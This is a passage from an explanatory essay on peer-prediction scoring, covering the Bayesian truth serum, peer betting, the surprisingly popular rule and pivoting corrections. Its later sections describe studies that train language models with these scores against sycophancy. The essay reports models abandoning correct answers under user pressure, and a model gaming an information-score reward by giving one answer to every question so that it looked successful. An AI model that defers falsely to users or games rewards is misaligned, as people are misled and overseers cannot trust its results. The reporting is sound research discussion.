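Lehmann also cites a 2011 experiment by Shaw and others in which people judged the quality of content more accurately after reading the promise than when the researchers paid them under a proper scoring rule. If a claim about incentives can work better than real incentives, an owner can infer very little about the scoring rule from success with the promise.

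### Showing the scores

A few experiments did let people respond to the scores. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, after each item, participants saw what both possible answers paid. Among those who also earned 25 cents per claim, the rate of false claims fell by about 18 percentage points from the first item to the last. The other groups showed no such trend, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Some people seem to have tried exaggerating, seen that it lost them money, and stopped.

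This result may not be reliable. The group that Weaver and Prelec compared with the oath-takers had almost the same instructions and feedback and also earned money for claims. It showed no meaningful trend, although its payments were smaller.

Their third experiment left out the promise. The 27 participants were told only that their earnings would depend on their own response and those of earlier participants. They were not asked to be honest or to make forecasts. The payments were the final ones from the BTS group in the second experiment, and participants again saw them after each item.

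Over the whole survey, these people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the second experiment's control group and 13% in its BTS group. The rate fell as they gained experience. In the last quarter of the survey it was lower than in both other groups, though only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

Lehmann accepts this as evidence that the scoring itself can work, and it is, but only for a narrow case. With invented items, the feedback resembles an answer key. Someone who claims to know an invented name and immediately loses money learns not to do it again. A customer who pretends to like a coffee would learn less from losing money, because an honest answer also loses money when it is less common than forecast. She would have to compare her honest and dishonest answers over many coffees to find out which earned more.

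The scores that the 27 participants earned also came from an earlier, mostly honest group. If everyone had started without the promise and earned money for each claim, the scores might have rewarded exaggeration, as they did in the first experiment for the group with only the ten-cent payments. An owner who wants people to learn from the payments alone should therefore first collect answers from a group she has good reason to trust.

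Frank and colleagues compared the promise alone with the promise and visible scores. They paid online workers a cent for each point they reported on five private rolls of a die, and placed the current information score beside each possible answer for one group. The chi-squared statistic, which here measures how far the reported rolls were from a fair die's, was:

| Group | People | Distance from a fair die |
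|---|---|---|
| No promise | 1,050 | 387 |
| Promise | 1,010 | 148 |
| Promise and visible scores | 947 | 101 |

The promise accounted for most of the improvement, and the difference between the last two groups was not significant. Some people in every group reported five sixes, which should happen about once in 7,776 attempts. Fewer did so in the two groups with the promise.

Visible scores had a larger effect when workers chose their own pay for answering 20 questions about American state capitals. They could ask for any multiple of ten cents up to a dollar. Fewer people asked for the full dollar with the promise than without it, and visible scores produced a new cluster of requests for 80 cents. Frank and colleagues suggest that the scores revealed a group of people willing to work for that amount. But the workers could see the score for each option before choosing, and the top third of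 scorers would receive $1.50, so some may have chosen an option because it had a good score. Nobody knows the honest distribution of requests, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

### Explaining the payments in full

A simpler payment rule can be explained to respondents in full. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, let respondents bet on how common "yes" will be. The owner announces the expected share of "yes" answers. Anyone who answers "yes" earns the actual share minus the expected share, multiplied by a fixed amount of money. Anyone who answers "no" earns the expected share minus the actual share, multiplied by the same amount.

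Suppose the canteen announces 60% and multiplies the difference by $10. As in a Bayesian market with a price of 60 cents, honest answers then earn money on average: about 67 cents for a customer who likes the new coffee and a dollar for one who dislikes it. Before tasting, each customer has a 60% chance of liking the coffee, so the tasting is worth:

0.6 × $0.67 + 0.4 × $1.00 = $0.80

A customer who bets without tasting expects to earn nothing. If the others taste the coffee and answer honestly, she does best to do the same, as long as she would accept less than 80 cents for the trouble. Everyone must also have started with the same expectation of 60%, though their priors can otherwise differ. If everyone gives the same answer, the owner cancels all the bets and nobody earns anything.

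In the first of two online experiments, participants had to work out which of two boxes was the "true" one. Each box held blue and yellow marbles, and participants knew only a little about the mix. They could guess immediately or first do an unpaid chore to see a marble drawn from the true box. Some received a flat fee, some a reward for choosing correctly, and some made peer bets. Lehmann stresses that the instructions fully explained the bets and never hinted that honesty was the best strategy.

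Rewarding correct choices increased the share of people who did the chore by about 23 percentage points over the flat fee. Peer betting, which doesn't use the correct answer, produced nearly two-thirds of that increase. People who did the chore also chose the right box more often. This is probably the best evidence so far that people respond to this kind of payment rule itself, rather than to a claim about it. But the boxes closely matched the theory's assumptions, and participants had no reason to hide what they had seen.

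The second experiment tested the rule on mildly embarrassing questions during the Covid-19 pandemic, such as whether people had stood less than six feet from someone in a queue. The announced share was the previous week's rate of rule-breaking. More people admitted to breaking the guidelines with peer betting than with a flat fee, and Lehmann puts the increase at 10%. Baillon and colleagues ruled out that merely mentioning the previous week's figure had caused the increase.

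But they could not check the admissions, and explaining the bets in full creates another possible cause for them. A person who thought that others were growing tired of the rules could bet on "yes" even if she had kept to them herself. The theory excludes this by assuming that everyone regards last week's rate as the best forecast for this week. Participants also said they understood the survey less well with the bets than without them. Lehmann mentions another experiment, with the closely related Bayesian market, in which paying people made them no more truthful than simply asking them.

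Explaining a more complicated payment rule can do harm. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a scoring rule designed to make honest reporting the best strategy even for people who dislike risk. Participants reported a probability that the researchers already knew, so errors were easy to detect. When participants received full information about the payments, more than 40% of reports were wrong. BTS is a different rule, but it would be no easier to explain. Understanding the payments doesn't necessarily make people honest either, since Gao and colleagues' players used their payment table to coordinate on false claims.

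An owner with a yes/no question and a good estimate of the expected share can therefore explain a peer bet and let people act on it. She has much less reason to explain the BTS formula. If she uses BTS, she is in practice choosing between making a promise, which she must be able to defend, and giving feedback.

### Whether the promise is true

Weaver and Prelec told participants that "people who tell the truth score higher overall". This was a reasonable description of their own survey, since even participants paid extra for each claim earned far more than they would have by claiming everything.

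The general claim is less secure, because researchers can't guarantee that the other respondents will be honest and that the theorem's assumptions will hold. Lehmann therefore considers the promise potentially deceptive. Researchers who score forecasters against real outcomes often leave out the mathematics too, but their promise doesn't depend on what other people do.

The promise can also be false for the people researchers most need to persuade. The customer who disliked the coffee but knew that most people would like it lost about $1.25 by being honest. Someone with a stigmatised habit may know that it is rare and have reason to think that others overestimate how common it is. If she believes the researcher and admits to the habit, she may lose money as well as privacy.

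Some versions of the promise are worse than others. Frank and colleagues told workers that their score "indicates how truthful and informative you are". The score can't show that, because liars and honest people who give the same answer get the same information score. John and colleagues promised respondents that the scoring rewarded truth, but also asked them to estimate what share of the guilty would admit it. As Lehmann notes, that question presupposes that some respondents will lie, in which case the theorem behind the promise no longer applies.

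Researchers can check afterwards whether the method's assumptions failed. Lehmann gives the example of a 2019 survey in which Zhou and others asked experts to forecast energy prices. For oil in Australia, forecasts of a rise of 11% to 25% or of more than 50% scored well, while forecasts between those ranges had a negative score. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the assumptions had failed. The pattern is a reason for suspicion, but chance could also produce it if only a few experts chose each range.

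The case for the promise is that it often works and is meant to obtain honest answers. But Weaver and Prelec themselves object to the "bogus pipeline", in which researchers attach people to a fake lie detector, because it is deceptive. BTS differs from a fake lie detector only to the extent that its scores favour honesty. Lehmann also warns that if researchers overuse the promise, respondents may learn that it isn't quite true and stop trusting instructions. That would hurt other studies too, especially on websites where the same people take many surveys.

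The owner could more accurately promise that the scoring is designed to reward honest answers on average, if most other people also answer honestly. She could also run a pilot that includes some questions whose answers she can check, then tell respondents how much honest and false answers earned in it. She should not claim that the score can detect lies.

It isn't known whether a more careful promise would persuade people as well as the bold ones did. To study how wording affects people, Lehmann suggests giving two groups different but equally correct explanations of the same payments and comparing how they behave.

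## Using the forecasts to correct the group's answer

Forecasts can also help an owner who doesn't pay respondents for honesty. When a question has a correct answer, comparing the forecasts with the share of respondents who actually gave each answer can reveal it, sometimes even if most respondents are wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted, rather than going with the majority.

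### Philadelphia and Columbia

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 67% of respondents said yes. Most people probably remember only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in Pennsylvania.

People who know about Harrisburg tend to know that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. People who say yes have no reason to expect disagreement. Both groups therefore forecast a lot of "yes" answers, and Prelec gives the average forecast as 77%. "No" was ten points more common than forecast, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

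The rule can also select the majority's answer. When respondents were asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, 64% correctly said yes, while the average forecast was that 59% would, so the rule selected yes.

Giving more weight to confident respondents would not have corrected the Philadelphia answer, because the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues prove that even ideal respondents' answers and confidence can't always identify the right answer. They do so with a simple model of each question:

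| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance that "yes" is correct | 58% | 33% |
| Share who would say "yes" if it were correct | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would say "yes" if it were wrong | 67% | 17% |
| Confidence of those who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Actual share of "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Average forecast of "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

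The answers and the confidence are identical for the two questions, and only the forecasts differ.

### Why the rule works with two answers

Suppose answer A is correct. Let *a* be the share of people who vote for it, and *b* the share who would vote for it if it were wrong.

1. People vote for A if they think it is more than 50% likely. Those who vote for A therefore give it a higher probability than those who don't. The prior is an average of the two groups' beliefs, so a vote for A raises the probability of A above the prior.
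2. By Bayes' rule, votes for A must then be more common when A is correct than when it is wrong, so *a* is greater than *b*.
3. A respondent who gives A a probability of *q* forecasts a share of *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*. This is less than *a* unless she is certain of A.
4. If anyone votes for the wrong answer, not everyone is certain of A, so the average forecast is less than *a*. The actual share is *a*, so A is more popular than forecast and the other answer is less popular.

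*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) presents the same argument as a chain of inequalities. In the Philadelphia model, 67% of people say "yes", and 95% would if Philadelphia really were the capital. Every forecast lies between these two shares, at 71% for people who say "no" and 86% for people who say "yes".

The proof relies on most of the assumptions behind BTS, including a common prior, independent signals and a very large group. Respondents must also know how people would vote in each case, though not which case is real. Their forecasts can be imperfect. If each person considered only the case she thought more likely, the average forecast for Philadelphia would be 86% "yes", and the rule would still choose "no".

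Even under these assumptions, the rule can find only the answer that the respondents' evidence supports, which may be wrong if that evidence is misleading. For questions about the future, Prelec and colleagues suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence".

### Tests on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. The last two columns of this table show how much respondents' forecasts depended on their own answers. For example, people who judged a skin lesion malignant expected 79% of dermatologists to call it malignant, while those who judged it benign expected 34% to do so.

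| Question | Respondents | Items | Forecast by people who chose the answer | Forecast by the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city the state capital? | 51 business students, 32 Princeton students and 33 people at MIT | 50 per group | 73% | 49% |
| Is this general-knowledge statement true? | 39 online workers | 80 | 59% | 45% |
| Is this skin lesion malignant? | 25 dermatologists | 80 | 79% | 34% |
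| Is this artwork worth over $30,000? | 20 MIT students | 90 | 46% | 22% |
| Is this artwork worth over $30,000? | 20 art professionals | 90 | 53% | 14% |

Overall, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items for which respondents also stated their confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

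The rule worked best on state capitals, where it made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote. On general knowledge it made only 14% fewer. The rule almost always agrees with the majority when the average forecast is close to 50%, and the average forecast was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the general-knowledge statements, compared with 22% of the other items.

The rule can correct excessive caution, as it did with the artworks. People know that expensive art is rare, so they hesitate to call any particular piece expensive. The average art professional had about a 30% chance of correctly judging a $100,000 work to be worth over $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals got this right only about 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

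Some of these questions were unusually favourable to the rule. Every question about capitals named the state's largest city, which encourages a mistake that informed people can foresee. Prelec and colleagues chose the general-knowledge statements so that the majority would be wrong about half of them. In an ordinary survey the majority may be right much more often, which leaves less to correct.

### Tests on future events

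The results are weaker for predictions. In the studies in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, people predicted football games, American elections and basketball games. This table shows the share of outcomes each method predicted correctly, where "experts" are people who scored well on a knowledge test.

| Predictions | Outcomes | Majority vote | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
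|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 216 | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Football, experts | 216 | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Elections, everyone | 110 | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Elections, experts | 110 | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 465 | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The rule did best in every row except the first, but among the football experts it beat a majority vote by only two and a half games. In an earlier football study by Lee and others, a majority vote did better than the rule, even among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Game results also depend on luck, and combining people's answers can't recover information that none of them has.

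The rule may also do worse when the respondents are language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that it was less accurate than a majority vote at combining their answers.

### How the rule fails

An informed minority may not realise how little other people know. Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles, though most people would probably guess the opposite. Suppose 30% of respondents know this and forecast that 15% will say "west", while the other 70% forecast 10%. The average forecast is 11.5%, so "west" is surprisingly popular. But if the informed people thought the fact was well known and forecast 80%, the average would be:

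0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%

"West" would then be slightly less common than forecast, and the rule would choose the wrong answer.

A similar misjudgement can overturn a correct majority. Suppose 80% of respondents correctly answer "yes" when asked whether Atlanta is the capital of Georgia. They think this is obvious and forecast that 90% of people will say "yes", while the other 20% forecast 60%. The average forecast is 84%, which is higher than the actual 80%, so the rule wrongly selects "no".

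Respondents who find forecasting difficult may say 50%. This makes the rule more likely to choose the majority's answer, which is harmless when the majority is right. But if about four in ten respondents in the Philadelphia survey had replaced their forecasts with 50%, the average forecast would have dropped below 67% and the rule would have given the majority's wrong answer. Random forecasts have the same effect on average, but in a small group they can also produce a wrong answer by chance.

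With small groups, the rule can also go wrong by chance. In the Philadelphia model with ten respondents, the rule is right about 90% of the time and a majority vote about 8%. But if Philadelphia really were the capital and eight of the ten said yes, the average forecast would be 83%, higher than the actual 80%, so the rule would choose "no" and overturn a correct majority. At least two of the ten would say no, leading to this error, about 8% of the time.

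With very few respondents, the share who gave each answer means little. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes an attempt to combine marks from only three AI models. The researchers averaged the models' forecasts and chose the mark with the highest average. This variant doesn't compare forecasts with actual shares, and the researchers treat its results as exploratory.

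### More than two answers

With a longer list, several answers can be more popular than forecast, and the correct one may not have the biggest lead. Suppose respondents choose between three cities as the capital of Pennsylvania and consider them equally likely beforehand. They would answer as follows:

| If the capital were | Say Harrisburg | Say Philadelphia | Say Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrisburg | 10% | 60% | 30% |
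| Philadelphia | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| Pittsburgh | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The capital is Harrisburg, so the first row gives the actual shares. If everyone forecasts correctly from their own signal, the results are:

| Answer | Actual share | Average forecast | Difference in points | Adjusted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrisburg | 10% | 6.9% | +3.1 | 1.50 |
| Philadelphia | 60% | 51.3% | +8.7 | 1.29 |
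| Pittsburgh | 30% | 41.9% | −11.9 | 0.64 |

Choosing the largest difference gives Philadelphia, which is wrong. The last column shows a remedy that Prelec and colleagues prove works under their assumptions. For each pair of answers, the owner takes the forecast that people who chose the first answer made for the second, and divides it by the forecast that people who chose the second made for the first. People who chose Harrisburg forecast 50% for Philadelphia, while people who chose Philadelphia forecast about 7.1% for Harrisburg, so the ratio is 7. The ratio with Pittsburgh is also 7, and an answer's ratio with itself is always 1. The owner adds up the ratios and multiplies the total by the answer's actual share:

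Harrisburg: 0.1 × (1 + 7 + 7) = 1.5

The correct answer has the highest adjusted vote if each signal corresponds to one answer and the people who choose an answer think it more likely than anyone else does. In practice, the result depends heavily on small groups of respondents. In a survey of 30 people, only about three would say Harrisburg, and one careless forecast could change the result.

Rankings are harder still, because every possible order is a separate answer. Five items can be ranked in 120 ways, and respondents would have to forecast the share of people choosing each one. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues describe this problem in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) and develop a method that asks each person for only part of their ranking and forecast.

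### Correcting numerical estimates

The usual way to combine numerical estimates is to average them. This tends to cancel out individual errors, but not errors that come from shared information.

Suppose the canteen asks its staff how many cups of the new coffee it will sell next week. They all know that the old coffee sold 100 cups. Each also has private evidence, such as comments from customers, which points to 200 on average. If 200 is right but everyone weights the old sales figure and their own evidence equally, the average estimate will be 150, however many people the canteen asks.

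Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, correct for this by also asking respondents to forecast the average of the others' estimates. Someone who estimates 150 cups expects other people's private evidence to point to about 150. She also expects them to give the old figure half the weight, so she forecasts an average of 125. The gap between 150 and 125 shows the direction in which private evidence has moved people. In the simplest version, called minimal pivoting, the owner adds this gap to the average estimate:

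150 + (150 − 125) = 175

The ideal correction depends on the share of people who have private evidence and the weight they give it. In a large group, it equals the gap divided by the product of these two numbers. Here everyone has private evidence and gives it a weight of one half, so the ideal correction is 25 / 0.5 = 50 cups. The owner usually doesn't know either number. Minimal pivoting assumes both are 1, which makes the correction as small as possible.

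Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes adding twice the gap. In Rilling's model of a large group, this is the largest multiple that never has a higher expected squared error than the simple average. If the right figure is still 200 cups, the results are:

| Share of people with private evidence × its weight | Average estimate | Average forecast of others | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
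|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 125 | 106 | 144 | 163 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 125 | 175 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 181 | 199 | 208 |

The neutral pivot overshoots when people have a lot of private evidence, but it is still slightly closer than the simple average.

Rilling compared these methods on data from twelve earlier experiments. The comparison also included a weighted average that Palley and Satopää proposed in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (2023). It uses the forecasts to give each person a separate weight, with the aim of counting the shared information only once. The "surprising overshoot" method, by Peker, finds the share of people whose forecast of the average was too high, then chooses the estimate that the same share of estimates exceed. This table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) on some of the tasks:

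| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Palley and Satopää's weights | Surprising overshoot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 394 | 403 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 8.17 | 8.29 | 7.79 |
| Bias of a coin, when some people have extra evidence | 12.8 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Easiest general-knowledge statements | 0.319 | 0.274 | 0.260 | 0.236 | 0.238 |
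| Hardest general-knowledge statements | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.440 | 0.422 |
| Basketball, last 16 teams | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.424 | 0.438 | 0.423 |

The neutral pivot had the smallest error in eight of the twelve experiments and beat the simple average in all of them. The gains varied from 27% for the coins to 9% for calories and 3% for the basketball games, where the difference was not statistically significant. Corrections also can help less when the true value is extreme. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, minimal pivoting helped most when the chance of heads was near 50% and least when near 0% or 100%.

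### Giving some respondents more weight

Martinie and colleagues weight each person's probability by the gap between it and that person's forecast of the average probability. They tested this on 500 true-or-false science statements from American school lessons, with 459 online participants each judging 100 statements. They also made the combined probabilities more extreme, because averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%.

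On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means perfect predictions, Martinie and colleagues' method scored 6.6 points higher than the simple average and 4.2 points higher than minimal pivoting. It still led by 6.2 and 3.4 points when they also made those methods' probabilities more extreme. Its advantage over the simple average was about 9 points on the hardest statements. On the easiest statements, it did no better than the more extreme version of the average, and on a set of basketball predictions it did no better than any of the alternatives. The researchers suggest that the basketball data included no experts.

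The coffee survey shows why experts matter. Suppose customers who have tasted the coffee state the chance that it is a hit and forecast the average of the others' answers. Ideally, the combined estimate would be 100% for a hit and 0% for a flop:

| | Simple average | Weighted by gap | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 58% | 55% | 65% | 72% |
| Flop | 42% | 38% | 35% | 28% |

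Weighting by the gap improves the estimate for a flop but worsens it for a hit, because customers who dislike the coffee have larger gaps in both cases. Everyone has tasted the coffee once, so the method has no experts to weight more heavily. Martinie and colleagues promise an improvement only on average over many questions.

Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, instead look for people who forecast others' answers accurately. They found that this method did at least as well as several earlier ones, including the surprisingly popular rule. It carries the same risk as screening by forecasts, since someone can predict others' answers well without knowing the subject.

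Owners can also weight people by their BTS scores. Prelec argues that respondents who answer without consulting their own opinion pull the result towards what everyone expected beforehand, and that giving low scorers less weight moves it back. Weighting too heavily moves it too far. In an unpublished American election survey he describes, the voting intentions of the lowest-scoring fifth poorly predicted how they later said they had voted.

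### Correcting answers is different from paying for honesty

None of these corrections requires paying people to be honest. The business students who answered the questions about capitals received only feedback on the results, and Martinie and colleagues paid everyone a flat $4. Paying for honesty also would not have corrected the answer about Philadelphia, because the 67% of respondents who said yes were probably sincere.

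But the corrections assume that people answer and forecast honestly, and someone who cares about the result may not. Suppose a group of 33 answers as in the Philadelphia survey, except that four people who want "yes" to win lower their forecasts for it from 90% to 1%. The average forecast falls from 77% to about 66%, just below the actual share of "yes" answers, so the rule chooses "yes".

Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents by their Bayesian truth serum (BTS) scores when the subject is controversial. Each of the four would then lower her prediction score from −0.20 to about −2.4, which would cost her about $3.35 at $1.50 per point. That may not deter someone with a strong interest in the result.

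## Language models as the respondents

The respondents who wanted "yes" to win had a reason to accept lower scores. Language models can have a similar bias towards the view of whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. One cause is training on human ratings, because raters often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Instead of paying a model for high scores, its developer can train it to give more answers like the ones that score well.

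In August 2026, Mytsyk and colleagues published experiments that used BTS scores in this way. In one example, a user says that he is from Erdenet and that Erdenet is the capital of Mongolia. The question is whether the capital is Ulaanbaatar, which it is.

### One model as a group of 64

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Mytsyk and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question and treated each response as a separate respondent. Each contained some reasoning, an answer of "true" or "false", and a forecast of the percentage of respondents who would answer "true". Without using the correct answers, the researchers calculated each response's BTS score, then adjusted the model to make responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

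Some of Prelec's assumptions hold better for these samples than for people. All 64 responses come from the same model and prompt, so they share a prior, to the extent that a model has one. They are also independent, because the model generates each one without the others in its context.

Stochastic relevance is less certain. It requires the answer in one response to be evidence about the answers in the other 63. Mytsyk and colleagues did not measure whether this holds, but they argue that it does, because a model generating a single response has no access to how often it gives each answer. They also assigned a random role and goal to each question, such as a conspiracy theorist who wants to be entertaining, to make those frequencies harder to predict.

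Another problem is that the prompt asked what percentage of "people on Earth" would say "true", but the researchers scored the forecasts against the model's own 64 answers. They reasoned that a model trained on human writing could use human opinion as a stand-in for its own responses, but acknowledge that they didn't verify this.

Three responses to the question about Mongolia show why it matters. All three answered "false", but one forecast that 50% would say "true" and the other two forecast 95%. Those may be sensible forecasts about people, but they are poor forecasts of the model's answers. If these three were the whole group, the scores would be:

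| Answer | Forecast of "true" | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "False" | 50% | +2.23 | −0.69 | +1.54 |
| "False" | 95% | +2.23 | −3.00 | −0.77 |
| "False" | 95% | +2.23 | −3.00 | −0.77 |

Training on these scores would improve the forecasts, but it couldn't favour the correct answer, because no response gave it. If every response later gave the same answer and forecast 100% for it, all the scores would be zero and the model would learn nothing more from the question. The method therefore needs at least some responses that don't go along with the user.

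### What the training changed

Mytsyk and colleagues wrote 1,000 true/false questions with ChatGPT's help and paired each with a user's opinion. They trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 800 of the questions and tested it on another 100. They asked the model each test question twice, once with the user's opinion and once without.

Training reduced the share of questions on which the opinion changed the model's answer from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with the opinion present and fell from 97% to 95% without it. The test prompt asked only for an answer, so the improvement carried over to questions that don't ask for a forecast.

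It is less clear that the model was deferring to users before training. In another example, a user claims that prenatal vitamins cause birth defects, and the model is asked whether pregnant people should take them. The untrained model reasoned that the user's claim was false, then answered "false". The three responses about Mongolia did the same. Mytsyk and colleagues count these answers as sycophantic because they match the user's view, but the model seems to have judged the user's statement instead of the question. Some of the improvement may come from correcting this confusion. The confusion would produce a wrong answer only when the correct answer is "true", so separate results for those questions would show how much it mattered.

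The model gave in more clearly in a second test, where the user kept objecting over five turns. In one conversation it defended hydroelectricity, then reversed its answer when the user disagreed without giving a reason. After training, it went an average of 3.6 turns before first departing from the expected answer, up from 2.8. In some of these conversations, a model could get a perfect score by repeating one answer throughout.

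The results for other models were mixed. Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the training with four more models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. When the prompt asked only for an answer, the share of changed answers on the true/false questions rose by one percentage point for Llama, two for Qwen and three for Gemma. Qwen had little room to improve because it had changed only 10% of its answers before the training. The share fell by nine points for Phi-3, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which version of that model to test. All five models did better in the five-turn conversations, three of them significantly.

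The researchers also trained each model only once per setting. With 100 test questions, each question accounts for one percentage point, and another run could give noticeably different results.

The method needed about 80 times as much computation as two methods that train on correct answers, mainly because the model had to write 64 responses to every question. One of those two methods, which trains the model to give the correct answer whatever the user's opinion, reduced changed answers to 1%. A developer who has 800 questions with known answers would probably do better to train on those answers. BTS is more attractive when nobody knows the answers, but it is then harder to tell whether the training has worked.

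### Which part of the score did the work

Mytsyk and colleagues retrained SmolLM3 with other rewards. The table shows the changes in percentage points. They measured accuracy with the user's opinion present. A drop in changed answers is normally an improvement.

| Reward | Changed answers, answer-only prompt | Accuracy, answer-only prompt | Changed answers, forecast prompt | Accuracy, forecast prompt |
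|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BTS score | −19 | +13 | −19 | +20 |
| Information score alone | +24 | −29 | −24 | −25 |
| Prediction score alone | −14 | +11 | −21 | +20 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 | −22 | +22 |
| Robust BTS | +11 | −13 | 0 | −5 |
| Robust BTS with a fixed budget | 0 | −5 | −4 | +2 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 | −24 | +22 |

When trained with the information score alone, the model learned to give the same answer to every question if the prompt asked for a forecast. The user's opinion then never changed its answer, which would look like complete success to anyone who didn't check accuracy, but only 49% of its answers were correct. The canteen's customers could exploit the same weakness if the canteen paid them for the information score alone.

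It is harder to explain why the prediction score worked alone, because that score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model was told in its prompt that it would earn a reward for an answer "more common than expected", which could have affected its answers even when the reward didn't depend on them. Alternatively, responses that give the majority answer may also make better forecasts, as the customers who liked a hit did, so training on the prediction score would indirectly favour the majority answer. SmolLM3 was right about 80% of the time even under pressure, so the majority answer would usually be correct.

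Neither version of Robust BTS significantly reduced how often the model changed its answers, although the method's guarantee holds even in small groups. The Peer Truth Serum did, but it used no forecasts. It used the model's earlier responses to the same question to measure how common each answer was.

Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that a reward has to be higher for rarer answers, as it is in BTS and the Peer Truth Serum. Otherwise, a group that drifts towards the user's opinion still gets high rewards because its members agree. But the prediction score gives no extra reward for rare answers, and it worked nearly as well as the full score. Robust BTS could also have failed because of noise, since it scores each response against only two others, whereas BTS uses all 64 responses. Averaging Robust BTS scores over many pairs could help to separate these explanations.

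### Rewarding the majority answer

If the prediction score worked by favouring the majority, a developer might get the same result by rewarding the majority answer directly. Mytsyk and colleagues did not test this for sycophancy, but other researchers have used such rewards to improve reasoning. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes the basic method, which Zuo and others introduced in 2025. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and the responses that match it receive a reward.

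Test-time reinforcement learning with majority-vote labels applies the ESP Game's rule to a single model by rewarding responses that match the majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with two possible answers, the majority is usually correct only if each response has a better than even chance of being correct. If that chance is 60%, the majority of 65 responses is correct about 95% of the time. If it is 40%, the majority is correct about 5% of the time, and even less often with more responses. Training then makes the wrong answer more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes failures in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the votes with each round, and proposes checking the answers with an outside tool.

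In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) try to reward correct minority answers without an outside check on which answers are correct. They compare the responses' reasoning and confidence as well as their answers, and give each response a graded reward rather than an all-or-nothing one. A smaller group of responses that support one another closely can then score higher than a larger group whose responses support one another less.

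BTS can also favour a minority answer. Suppose 40 of 64 responses say "true" and 24 say "false", and every response forecasts 75% "true". A majority reward would reward only the 40 "true" responses. Under BTS, "true" has an information score of −0.18 and "false" has +0.41, so training would make "false" more common. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the forecasts for "true" are too high because the model has some evidence that the majority is wrong, or for an unrelated reason.

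### When models share the same mistakes

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models of between 4 and 235 billion parameters, without training them on the scores. Each model gave 25 answers to yes/no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, and also forecast the share of each answer. Neither a majority vote nor the surprisingly popular rule consistently beat a single response.

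On the expert questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was correct 80% of the time. But there were few questions, and the reversed rule did no better than chance on the other sets, so reversing the rule does not solve the problem. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that groups of language models rarely contain an informed minority like the people who knew about Harrisburg. When the models were uncertain, they were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the correct one.

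Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems where more than one model was wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. They even tended to agree when given a random string of characters and told to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, so shared knowledge can't fully explain the agreement.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of BTS was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but the versions had 21% to 32% less calibration error, meaning their confidence was closer to how often they were right. Liu attributes the loss of accuracy partly to the models' shared training data. If so, forecasts may be more useful for showing how much to trust a group of models than for choosing its answer.

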